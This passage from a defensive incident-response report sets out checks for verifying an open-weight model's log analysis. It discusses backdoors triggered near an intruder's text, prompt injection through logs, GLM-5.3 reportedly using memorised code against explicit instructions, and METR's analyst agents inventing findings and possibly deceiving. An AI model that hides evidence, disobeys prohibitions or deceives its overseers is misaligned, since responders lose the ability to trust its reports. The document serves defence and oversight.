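The researchers also removed the network logs and kept only those from individual machines. The reports no longer proved 35.5 per cent of the actions they had covered before, even though the remaining logs still contained the proof. Newly covered actions offset most of this loss, so the overall share of actions proved fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Some of this turnover may be normal variation between runs. In one case, an agent searched a web log that had been removed and never retrieved the records showing which program had created a suspicious file. A responder who saw only the report could easily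 mistake this omission for sabotage.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on 51 short scenarios. GPT-5 found all seven data thefts when the logs were condensed. The models did much worse at lateral movement, where an intruder moves from one machine to another. In logs from a large public dataset, the best model found 7 of 19 such connections and GPT-5 found one. Missing a connection is especially bad for containment, because the machine the intruder moved to stays off the list of machines to contain. Newer models are probably better at this.

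### Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested whether models could find places in open-source programs where the code fails to check that a user may see a record. It scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall R (the share of real flaws found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In Semgrep's test of finding flaws in code, GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39 per cent. F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one of them was 39 per cent or lower. Claude Code scored 37 per cent with one Claude model and 28 per cent with newer ones. GPT-5.5 scored 20 per cent in OpenAI's coding agent but 61 per cent in Semgrep's own software, which first lists the program's entry points and directs the model to them. The software around a model can therefore matter more than the choice of model. Semgrep ran the test only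 once, and finding flaws in code is a different task from reading logs.

A test by Graphistry, a company that makes investigation software, is closer to forensic work. *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (eWeek, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, the best result for an open-weight model. Claude Opus solved 35 when run with Graphistry's own software. The gap of seven could be partly chance, but GLM-5.2 still failed more than half of the 59 challenges.

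GLM-5.3 did better on Semgrep's benchmark, though Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* concludes that it still trails the frontier models. Its correct answers also warrant caution. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code. This broke no rule, but in separate tests the model repeatedly output memorised code even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

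Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the behaviour isn't unique to Chinese weights. It suggests that in forensic work, a model that recognises a well-known attack tool might report what the tool usually does instead of what the logs show it did.

### Five checks

A team can make these checks in order, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
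|---|---|---|
| Require a log reference for every claim | Invented events, unsupported conclusions | Anything left out of the report |
| Confirm with ordinary search tools | False references, omitted traces of a known type | Encoded traces, traces nobody thinks to look for |
| Plant known events and count how many the model reports | Carelessness, overload, rules that hide a whole type of event | An omission aimed at one trace |
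| Give the evidence to a model of different provenance | A backdoor or weakness in only one of the models | Shared weaknesses, an injection that works on both |
| Have a person review whatever decides containment | Conclusions that don't fit the raw records or the organisation | Evidence that never reaches that person |

### References that prove the claim

For each claim, the model should give the file name, line number and exact text of the records behind it. A script can check in seconds that every quoted line exists.

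A log line may be genuine and still not prove the model's claim. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web log that contains a request to print a system's password file, followed by a success code. These records show only that the request arrived and the server answered. To prove that the intruder obtained the file, a responder also needs a record of the command running and a network response with the file's contents.

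SecLog-Bench measures this kind of judgement. Eight models read 216 log excerpts and decided whether each showed preparation, execution, a result, or too little to tell. The best model was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. In the APTInvestBench logs, 70.1 per cent of the actions needed at least two records to prove them, so a claim often needs more than one reference.

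*SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of 794 test cases, treats an alert as a false alarm unless an investigation produces concrete evidence beyond the alert itself. Responders should require the same kind of evidence before accepting a model's finding, but they should not treat an unsupported warning as a false alarm, because it may still be a good lead.

If the model concludes that a machine is clean, it can't cite a log line as proof. It should instead list the searches that found nothing, and a responder should repeat those searches without the model.

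### What a random sample can show

Checking the report's references can't reveal what the model left out, so a responder has to start from the logs to find omissions. One method is to draw events at random, judge each one by hand, and see whether the report covers it correctly.

If the model omitted a share r of the events, the chance that n random events include none of the omitted ones is about (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing an omission rate of 1 per cent, the responder needs:

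0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 events, or about five hours' work at a minute each.

In a log the size of July's, with about 17,600 actions, an omission rate of 1 per cent would be 176 missing actions. If the model hid only one, the sample of 299 would have a 1.7 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would mean reading 16,720 actions, nearly the whole log. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't omit many actions, but almost no evidence that it isn't hiding a specific one.

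Most logs are harder to sample than July's, which came from the intruder's own records. In the APTInvestBench logs, less than 0.07 per cent of the records belonged to the attack. At least four times in five, a random sample of 299 records would contain none from the attack. It is better to sample only from machines and accounts the team already knows the intruder used.

### Searching for specific traces

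A search for a specific kind of trace works much better against a targeted omission, because it covers every line and doesn't depend on luck. For example, a script can:

1. List every outside address that contacted the compromised machines during the intrusion.
2. Remove the addresses that also appeared in the month before.
3. Remove the addresses in the model's report.

Each remaining address is either new and harmless or something the model missed. The second step would also wrongly remove a cloud service that both the company and the intruder used, or an address from an intrusion that began earlier than the team thinks. A team with a short list can skip that step.

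The same approach works for logins, new accounts, new access keys, scheduled tasks and programs that ran for the first time. The starting list has to come from somewhere other than the model, such as the firewall, the login system or the team's inventory of credentials, because a responder who searches only for the addresses in the report won't find any that it left out.

A plain search won't match encoded traffic, so the traffic has to be decoded first. If the model wrote the decoding script, a person should read the script and check that every message that went in also came out. Otherwise the script could drop an important message without anyone noticing, and every later search would run on incomplete text.

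### Planting known events

Before the analysis starts, a colleague can add made-up attack events to a copy of the logs, then count how many the model reports. Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack simulations, is a good source of these events, and Anand and colleagues used it to make many of their test scenarios. The team can run the simulations on a spare machine and change the times and machine names in the resulting logs to match the incident. The team must keep a list of the planted events so that nobody shuts down a server because of one.

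If the model reports 16 of 20 planted events, the team should assume that it also missed about a fifth of the similar real ones. If it found 400 real events, it would then have missed roughly 100 others. Even with a perfect score, the model may have missed real events, because a model that misses 14 per cent of such events would still report all 20 planted ones about one time in twenty. To rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent with the same confidence, the team would need to plant 59 events, and the model would have to report them all.

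A model that hides only one address would report every planted event. But a backdoor built in advance would probably follow a general rule, such as ignoring whatever appears near the trigger. The team can test for this by planting some events beside the intruder's commands and file names, and others far away. If the model reports the distant events but not the nearby ones, something in the intruder's text is probably affecting it. Nobody seems to have tried this on a backdoored model.

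### When a second model is independent

The second model should get the same evidence and instructions but not the first model's report, which could steer it towards the same conclusions. Responders can then check every difference between the two reports against the logs. A team with one server can load the second model after the first has finished. The second model may not need to be as large, since Anand and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes matched or beat bigger ones.

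Checking with a second model helps more when the two models make different mistakes. If each independently misses 20 per cent of events, both will miss only 4 per cent. If they miss the same events, the second model won't catch anything the first one missed.

Two models can share weaknesses, for example when one is a later version of the other. According to SiliconANGLE, GLM-5.3 is based on GLM-5.2, with more extensive training at the end, so a backdoor from GLM-5.2's early training could be in both. Two quantised builds of GLM-5.2 are even less independent.

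Developers also collect much of the same text from the web, so several of them could pick up the same poisoned documents.

Developers may also train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Graphistry's researchers suggested GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion remains unproven. If it is correct, GLM-5.2 may have inherited some of those models' blind spots, so GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would be a weaker check on its ordinary errors. They would still be a good check on a backdoor added at Z.ai, because nobody there could have changed them.

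Models from the same developer may also make similar errors. In Anand and colleagues' test on the public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116 of 145 harmless pieces of log as attacks, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 115. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 12. These similar totals don't prove that the models in each pair flagged the same pieces, but they are a reason to choose a second model from a different developer.

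Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for checking its findings against the evidence, because consistent results are little indication of what the model missed. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* found that Claude Opus reported almost the same flaws on every scan, with a stability score of 0.95 to 1.0, but had a coverage score of only 0.15.

Agreement between two unrelated models is better evidence against a backdoor than against prompt injection, since one planted instruction may fool both.

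### How METR checked its AI analysts

METR and Redwood Research faced this problem on a much larger scale when they examined the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the July attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how its three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read.

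METR called these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one described an attacker's malicious code change, submitted under a harmless-looking label, without making clear that it was deceptive.

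The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception either, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack. They saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have detected one. A response team that uses a single externally trained model has similar difficulty ruling out deception.

The investigators checked passages by hand and revised their prompts, but the agents wrote over a thousand pages, so the investigators still had to take much of the analysis on trust. To check whether their data was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. They also reconstructed the times of individual actions and tested the method against 20 exact times from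 OpenAI.

Random sampling suited the message check because the question was about an overall share. It would have had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one hidden message among roughly 63,000.

The investigators also repeated much of their work. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected with a simple search for use of the agents' main message board. They substantially expanded and revised the report because of this larger set. They also disclosed that they couldn't repeat every earlier experiment on it.

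### What a person should review

A response team has little time to read the evidence, so it should concentrate on the findings that, if wrong, could leave an intruder inside. These are mainly findings about the machines it plans to leave running, the credentials it doesn't plan to replace, and the time of the intruder's first action, which determines which backups are safe to restore. Trusting a compromised server can undo the whole response, which is worse than losing a few hours rebuilding a clean one.

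The reviewer should read the raw records and reach a view before seeing the model's conclusion. This reduces automation bias, and the reviewer may know things that aren't in the logs. For example, a model may classify an administrator's night-time login as routine when the reviewer knows that the administrator was on a flight.

### Rerunning the analysis after the emergency

Once the intruder is out, the team can make the checks it skipped. It should run an unrelated model on all the evidence, search for more kinds of traces, and investigate every difference from the original report. It should also replace any newly discovered credential, even if weeks have passed.

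The team can also investigate why the model missed something. Suppose the model omits an address and does so again in 19 of 20 reruns, but in only 2 of 20 after the team replaces an odd file name near the address with a neutral one. The file name is almost certainly part of the cause. If it reads like an instruction, prompt injection is the likelier explanation. If it is meaningless text and doesn't affect unrelated models, the team should suspect a backdoor and preserve the weights for outside experts. An omission that occurs randomly across reruns is more likely to be an ordinary error, though a backdoor can also trigger inconsistently.

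Such a test is only possible if the team kept the right records:

- the original evidence, and the exact pieces of it that the model received, in order
- every prompt, reply and tool result, including failed attempts
- the hashes of the weights and of the files around them
- the versions of the serving software and the type of processor
- the settings for temperature, context length and numerical precision
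- the date and time that the model could see

A backdoor that activates on a July date may not activate in September, so the team should restore the original date in the prompt and on the machine's clock before rerunning the model. Even then, one rerun isn't enough, because a server that handles several requests at once can produce slightly different text from identical inputs.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful example of this kind of record. It lists the precision, the processors and which settings followed Z.ai's recommendations. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check it had set the model up correctly. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, which shows how much a small missing detail can change a result.

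Logs may be the first evidence to disappear, because many systems delete them on a schedule. When the APTInvestBench researchers imposed different retention periods on different kinds of log, the share of attack actions that could still be proved fell from 97.3 to 65.3 per cent. During the emergency, the team should copy all the logs it might need, including those the model never read.

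## Deciding how much checking an emergency allows

While a team checks a model, the intruder may still be active. The team has to weigh the harm from that delay against the harm a backdoor in the model could do, usually before it knows much about either.

### The decision rule

A team should use the model when

B > p × q × D

- **B** is the loss the team avoids by working faster: the cost of an hour's delay times the hours the model saves, after deducting the time people spend checking its findings.
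- **p** is the chance that the weights contain a backdoor.
- **q** is the chance that something in this investigation activates the backdoor, if there is one.
- **D** is the damage an activated backdoor could do under the containment in place.

The right-hand side is the expected loss, meaning the average loss over many similar cases.

B is usually the easiest to estimate. A finance department can often put a price on an hour of downtime, and a rehearsal on an old incident shows how many hours the model saves compared with the team's next-best option, such as a hosted model or ordinary search tools. Those hours count only if they shorten the response. For example, reading the logs faster doesn't shorten it if everyone is waiting for a backup to restore.

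A team can estimate D roughly by listing what the model can reach. Nobody has measured p for a model like GLM-5.2, and q is mostly a guess about who the intruder is.

It helps to agree on the method before an incident. The US government's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a standard way of calculating risk helps an organisation set priorities and later compare estimated harm with actual harm. Its suggested factors for ranking incidents include what is known about the intruder, which affects q, and how easily the organisation could recover, which affects D.

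### A worked illustration

The figures here are hypothetical. Suppose each hour of delay costs a company $50,000 and the model saves 20 hours, so B is $1,000,000. The company puts p at 1 per cent and q at 10 per cent. Without containment, a backdoor could do $100 million of damage, and the expected loss is

0.01 × 0.10 × $100,000,000 = $100,000

If containment caps the damage at $2 million, the expected loss falls to $2,000. The model is worth using in both cases.

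The same arithmetic applies to each check, which is worth its delay if it lowers the expected loss by more than the delay costs. An hour spent on containment costs $50,000 and lowers the expected loss by $98,000, so it is worthwhile. A 24-hour scan that halves the chance of a backdoor lowers the expected loss by at most $50,000 but costs $1.2 million, which is more than the model saves in total. Even a perfect scan could save no more than $100,000, so it would not be worth a delay of more than two hours here.

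Running the scan before an incident delays nothing and takes only staff and computer time. If that time costs $5,000, the scan would easily be worth the money for a team that might run the model without containment. It would save only $1,000 on a single contained use, but one scan covers every later use of the same files. A team with a second server can also run the scan during the incident while using the model.

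Checking the files' hashes is a better use of time than scanning, because the 1 per cent figure applies only if the files are the ones a known party published. Hashing NVIDIA's build takes about 15 minutes, which would cost $12,500 if everyone had to wait. If skipping the check raised p to 10 per cent, the expected loss under containment would rise by $18,000.

The $2 million cap is the weakest number in the illustration, because even with containment, a false report could leave an intruder inside with access to everything that made up the $100 million. The cap is realistic only if the team also replaces exposed credentials and checks the findings against the evidence.

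### How fast intruders move

CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the intruders began stealing data within four minutes of entry. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

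Other companies report similar speeds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 incidents, gives 72 minutes from entry to data theft in the fastest cases. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* explains that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions and was 285 minutes a year earlier.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that when one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). But such hand-offs appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations that year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

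All three companies sell security services, and their cases may be worse than average. But a fast criminal can clearly finish stealing data before a team loads a large model, so people and ordinary scripts have to do the initial containment. The model becomes useful over the following hours, when the team works out which machines to rebuild and which credentials to replace.

Spies usually move more slowly than other intruders. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. An extra day of checking would lengthen a 122-day stay by less than 1 per cent, but a spy who noticed the investigation could use that day to start destroying evidence.

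State-backed spies are also the intruders most likely to have links to someone who can alter a model's weights. In an espionage case, then, delay tends to do less harm and q tends to be higher, and both favour more checking. In a ransomware case, every hour matters and the gang probably doesn't know any trigger, so both factors favour less checking.

### When the intruder may know the trigger

If the intruder can activate the backdoor at will, q is 100 per cent. In the illustration, the expected loss without containment becomes $1,000,000. The model saves the same amount, so using it only breaks even. Containment reduces the expected loss to $20,000.

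| | No containment | Damage capped at $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, 10% chance of activation | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss, intruder activates it at will | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of a backdoor at which the model stops paying, 10% chance of activation | 10% | None: it always pays |
| Chance of a backdoor at which the model stops paying, intruder activates it at will | 1% | 50% |

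A team that doesn't know who the intruder is can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the intruder has a link to whoever altered the weights. If q is 100 per cent with a link and 1 per cent without one, then

q = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9 per cent

Most of that comes from the possible link, so identifying the intruder could change the decision more than a scan would. A link can also raise p, because an intruder who knows which model the team uses may have supplied the altered copy.

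According to CrowdStrike's August report, a group linked to North Korea inserted a malicious package into 131 trusted packages for Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. A criminal group compromised more than 300 software dependencies in one day to collect credentials. Both groups attacked ordinary code rather than weights, so a team investigating either group should start with the packages that load and serve its model, especially recently installed ones.

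### Where the calculation fails

Multiplying two guesses gives a very uncertain result. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and q anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, the expected loss without containment ranges from $1,000 to $5 million. The $1 million the model saves falls within that range, so the rule doesn't settle whether to use it. With damage capped at $2 million, the expected loss ranges from $20 to $100,000, and the model is worth using across the whole range. A team that can't estimate the chance of a backdoor should therefore put its effort into limiting the damage.

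An average also hides losses that an organization can't recover from. In the illustration, uncontained use carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 million. A large bank could treat that as a $100,000 cost, but a company worth $50 million would be risking bankruptcy. Some harms can't sensibly be priced, such as a hospital losing the systems that keep patients alive or a newspaper exposing a confidential source.

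Before doing any arithmetic, a team should therefore rule out giving the model the means to cause harm that the organisation could not survive or undo. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* takes a similar view. CyberScoop quotes the publishing agencies' advice to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

The rule can also leave out other people's losses. A company may save money by working quickly while its customers bear most of the harm from a leak. Nelson and colleagues recommend that decisions during an incident take account of privacy, safety and reputation as well as security.

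### A team with a prepared model

A prepared team has a stored model, an offline copy of its hashes, two isolated machines, results from a rehearsal, and a written list of permitted tasks. In the first hour it should:

1. **Name an incident lead and start a log.** A paper notebook is enough, and the intruder can't read or alter it remotely.
2. **Contain what it already knows about.** Responders disconnect affected machines and revoke the credentials on them without waiting for the model.
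3. **Copy the logs** before any system deletes them.
4. **Prepare the model in parallel.** Someone who isn't needed for containment verifies the hashes, loads the model, and confirms that neither isolated machine can reach the internet or production.
5. **Approve a limited use.** The incident lead records which build the team is using, for which tasks, and why.
6. **Start with results that people can check quickly,** such as decoded traffic, an ordered list of events with log references, and addresses to search for.

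Nelson and colleagues note that choosing containment measures by hand is easier and faster when the organisation has set criteria in advance. One criterion they suggest is how long a measure will last, for example an emergency fix that someone must remove within hours or a workaround that can stay for two weeks. They also recommend letting responders choose containment actions themselves even when automated tools are available.

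During the rest of the first day, the team should check the model's work with planted events, ordinary searches and, if possible, a model from an unrelated developer. People should review every finding that would leave a machine running or a credential in use. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for an intruder's traces can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines nobody is watching.

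Recovering quickly can conflict with investigating thoroughly. One way to reduce this conflict is to rebuild the systems that are easy to rebuild right away and save careful analysis for those that are hard to replace.

The lead should repeat the calculation at each change of shift, because the costs change. Once the intruder has lost access, an hour's delay might cost $2,000 instead of $50,000. A 24-hour scan would then cost $48,000, slightly less than the $50,000 it could save a team that has no containment.

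### A team with nothing prepared

An unprepared team should not spend the first hour on a model. The download alone could take that long, and the people who could set the model up are needed elsewhere. In that hour the team should:

1. **Contain broadly.** Disconnecting more machines than seems necessary makes up for not yet knowing where the intruder has been.
2. **Call for help.** Nelson and colleagues list security companies, business partners, parent organisations and law enforcement as possible sources of responders.
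3. **Copy the logs** to a disk that the intruder can't reach.
4. **Find out which hosted models its contracts already allow,** and apply for approved security access, since a decision may take days.

Later that day, the incident lead should decide whether reading the evidence is slowing the response. If it isn't, people can keep using search tools. If it is, and the organisation is allowed to send the evidence outside, a hosted model is the quickest option to try.

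If the evidence has to stay in-house, the team can set up an open-weight model on clean hardware outside the affected network. The team should use a fixed revision from a known packager and confirm the hashes over a separate connection. It should then spend an hour isolating the model, skip scanning the weights, and have the model report on about 20 planted events before anyone relies on it.

Setup time reduces the time the model saves. If setup takes six hours, the 20 hours saved in the illustration become 14, worth $700,000. If people could finish the analysis in ten hours, the model would be ready too late to help much.

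A model set up in the middle of an attack should only read and write text, because a sandbox built at that point may well have a gap. A prepared team can give its model search tools because it has already tested the sandbox around them.

### Tasks and approval

| Task | Prepared team | Unprepared team | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining commands, decoding traffic, drafting a timeline | From the first hour | Once the model is isolated | Incident lead |
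| Running search tools on a read-only copy | From the first hour | Not during the emergency | Incident lead |
| Drafting a patch | Yes | Yes, for a small change | An engineer who has read every line |
| Concluding that a machine or credential is safe | Only as a suggestion | Only as a suggestion | A responder who has read the raw records |
| Shutting down or rebuilding a critical service | Only as a suggestion | Only as a suggestion | The organisation's leadership |
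| Changing production systems directly | No | No | Nobody |

Nelson and colleagues observe that leadership may hold the authority for high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service. The team should know who that is and how to reach them at night, because waiting three hours for an executive to answer the phone delays the response as much as three hours of checking.

According to CyberScoop, the agencies' guidance on AI agents is that a person should approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, never the agent, should decide which actions those are. For a response team, this means writing the table before the incident, because a tired lead might otherwise let the model do whatever seems most urgent.

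Other official advice is more general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends using AI to strengthen existing security practices, not to replace them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a profile that covers AI-enabled defence. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses how the institute might extend its response guidance to incidents involving AI.

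### When to stop using the model

Any responder should be able to stop the model, but only the incident lead should be able to restart it. The team should stop immediately if:

- a machine running the model or its tools tries to connect to the outside, and the team has already turned off usage reporting
- the model issues a tool call that has nothing to do with its task, or tries to change the evidence
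- a file's hash doesn't match the offline record, or the packager announces a breach
- the model reports planted events elsewhere in the logs but misses those beside the intruder's text
- evidence emerges that links the intruder to the developer, the packager or the software that loads the model

The team need not stop over a single missed address, because even sound models miss a lot. If the model repeatedly omits the same trace, the team should treat the omissions as a possible sign of a backdoor or prompt injection.

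The team should also stop using the model if correcting it takes longer than reading the logs themselves would, because B is then negative even if the weights are perfectly sound. Frequent refusals have a similar effect, so the team should count them, as Bianco recommends.

After they stop using the model, responders should preserve the weights, the workspace and the logs, and disconnect the machines without wiping them. They should treat the model's findings as leads and recheck every decision that relied on them, starting with the machines they left running. Stopping is much easier if a second model is already on disk, and a team without one is more likely to dismiss a warning.

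### Small organisations

Most small organisations can't keep an eight-processor server ready for an attack. A reader raised this problem in the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure and asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough. Another replied that four Sparks, small desktop machines from NVIDIA, could run GLM-5.2. Together the four have 512 gigabytes of memory, and the quantised weights take up about 459, so this is possible in theory but leaves little room for long logs.

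Smaller models can do narrower jobs, such as explaining a security alert. In November, Stratosphere Laboratory's *Summarizing Security Alerts on a Raspberry Pi, Part 1* (2026) tested small models for this task on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, without sending anything to the cloud. The researchers found that the software running the model mattered more than the choice of model, and that long prompts slowed some models much more than others. This kind of setup can't reconstruct an intrusion from thousands of log lines.

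Bruneau, who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, tried Google's Gemma 4 on the hashes of suspected malware. Bruneau concluded that the model gave a nice summary if it could use the right lookup sites, while VirusTotal, an online malware-checking service, gave the immediate risk assessment. A small organisation should therefore look up a suspicious file's hash before asking a model about it.

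Help Net Security's *Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations* describes a more ambitious system, a 14-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on 68,000 past incidents, each paired with a response plan. The model takes raw log text as input. At four bits per weight, it needs about seven gigabytes, which fits on many gaming graphics cards. Its size is also within the range on which Microsoft tested its backdoor scanner. A small team may therefore be able to vet this model better than a large team can vet GLM-5.2, though the smaller model will probably miss more.

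*When Frontier Models Say No*, by DeGrazia, advises forensic examiners to use both local and commercial models, since many workflows can switch between them. The advice not to rely on local models alone is more persuasive because DeGrazia teaches a course on them. A small firm could use a local model for files that contain passwords and a hosted one for the rest.

For many small organisations, the best preparation is a contract with an outside response company. The contract should specify what the company may do without asking and which AI models, if any, it may put the evidence into. Nelson and colleagues warn that such providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, so an intruder who compromises one could reach its customers too.

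On a small network, responders can also rely less on forensic analysis. Reinstalling 30 computers at two hours each takes 60 hours, or about two days for four people. If the organisation also replaces every password and key, it no longer needs a complete list of what the intruder touched. It still has to find out how the intruder got in, and check its backups for traces of the intrusion before restoring them.
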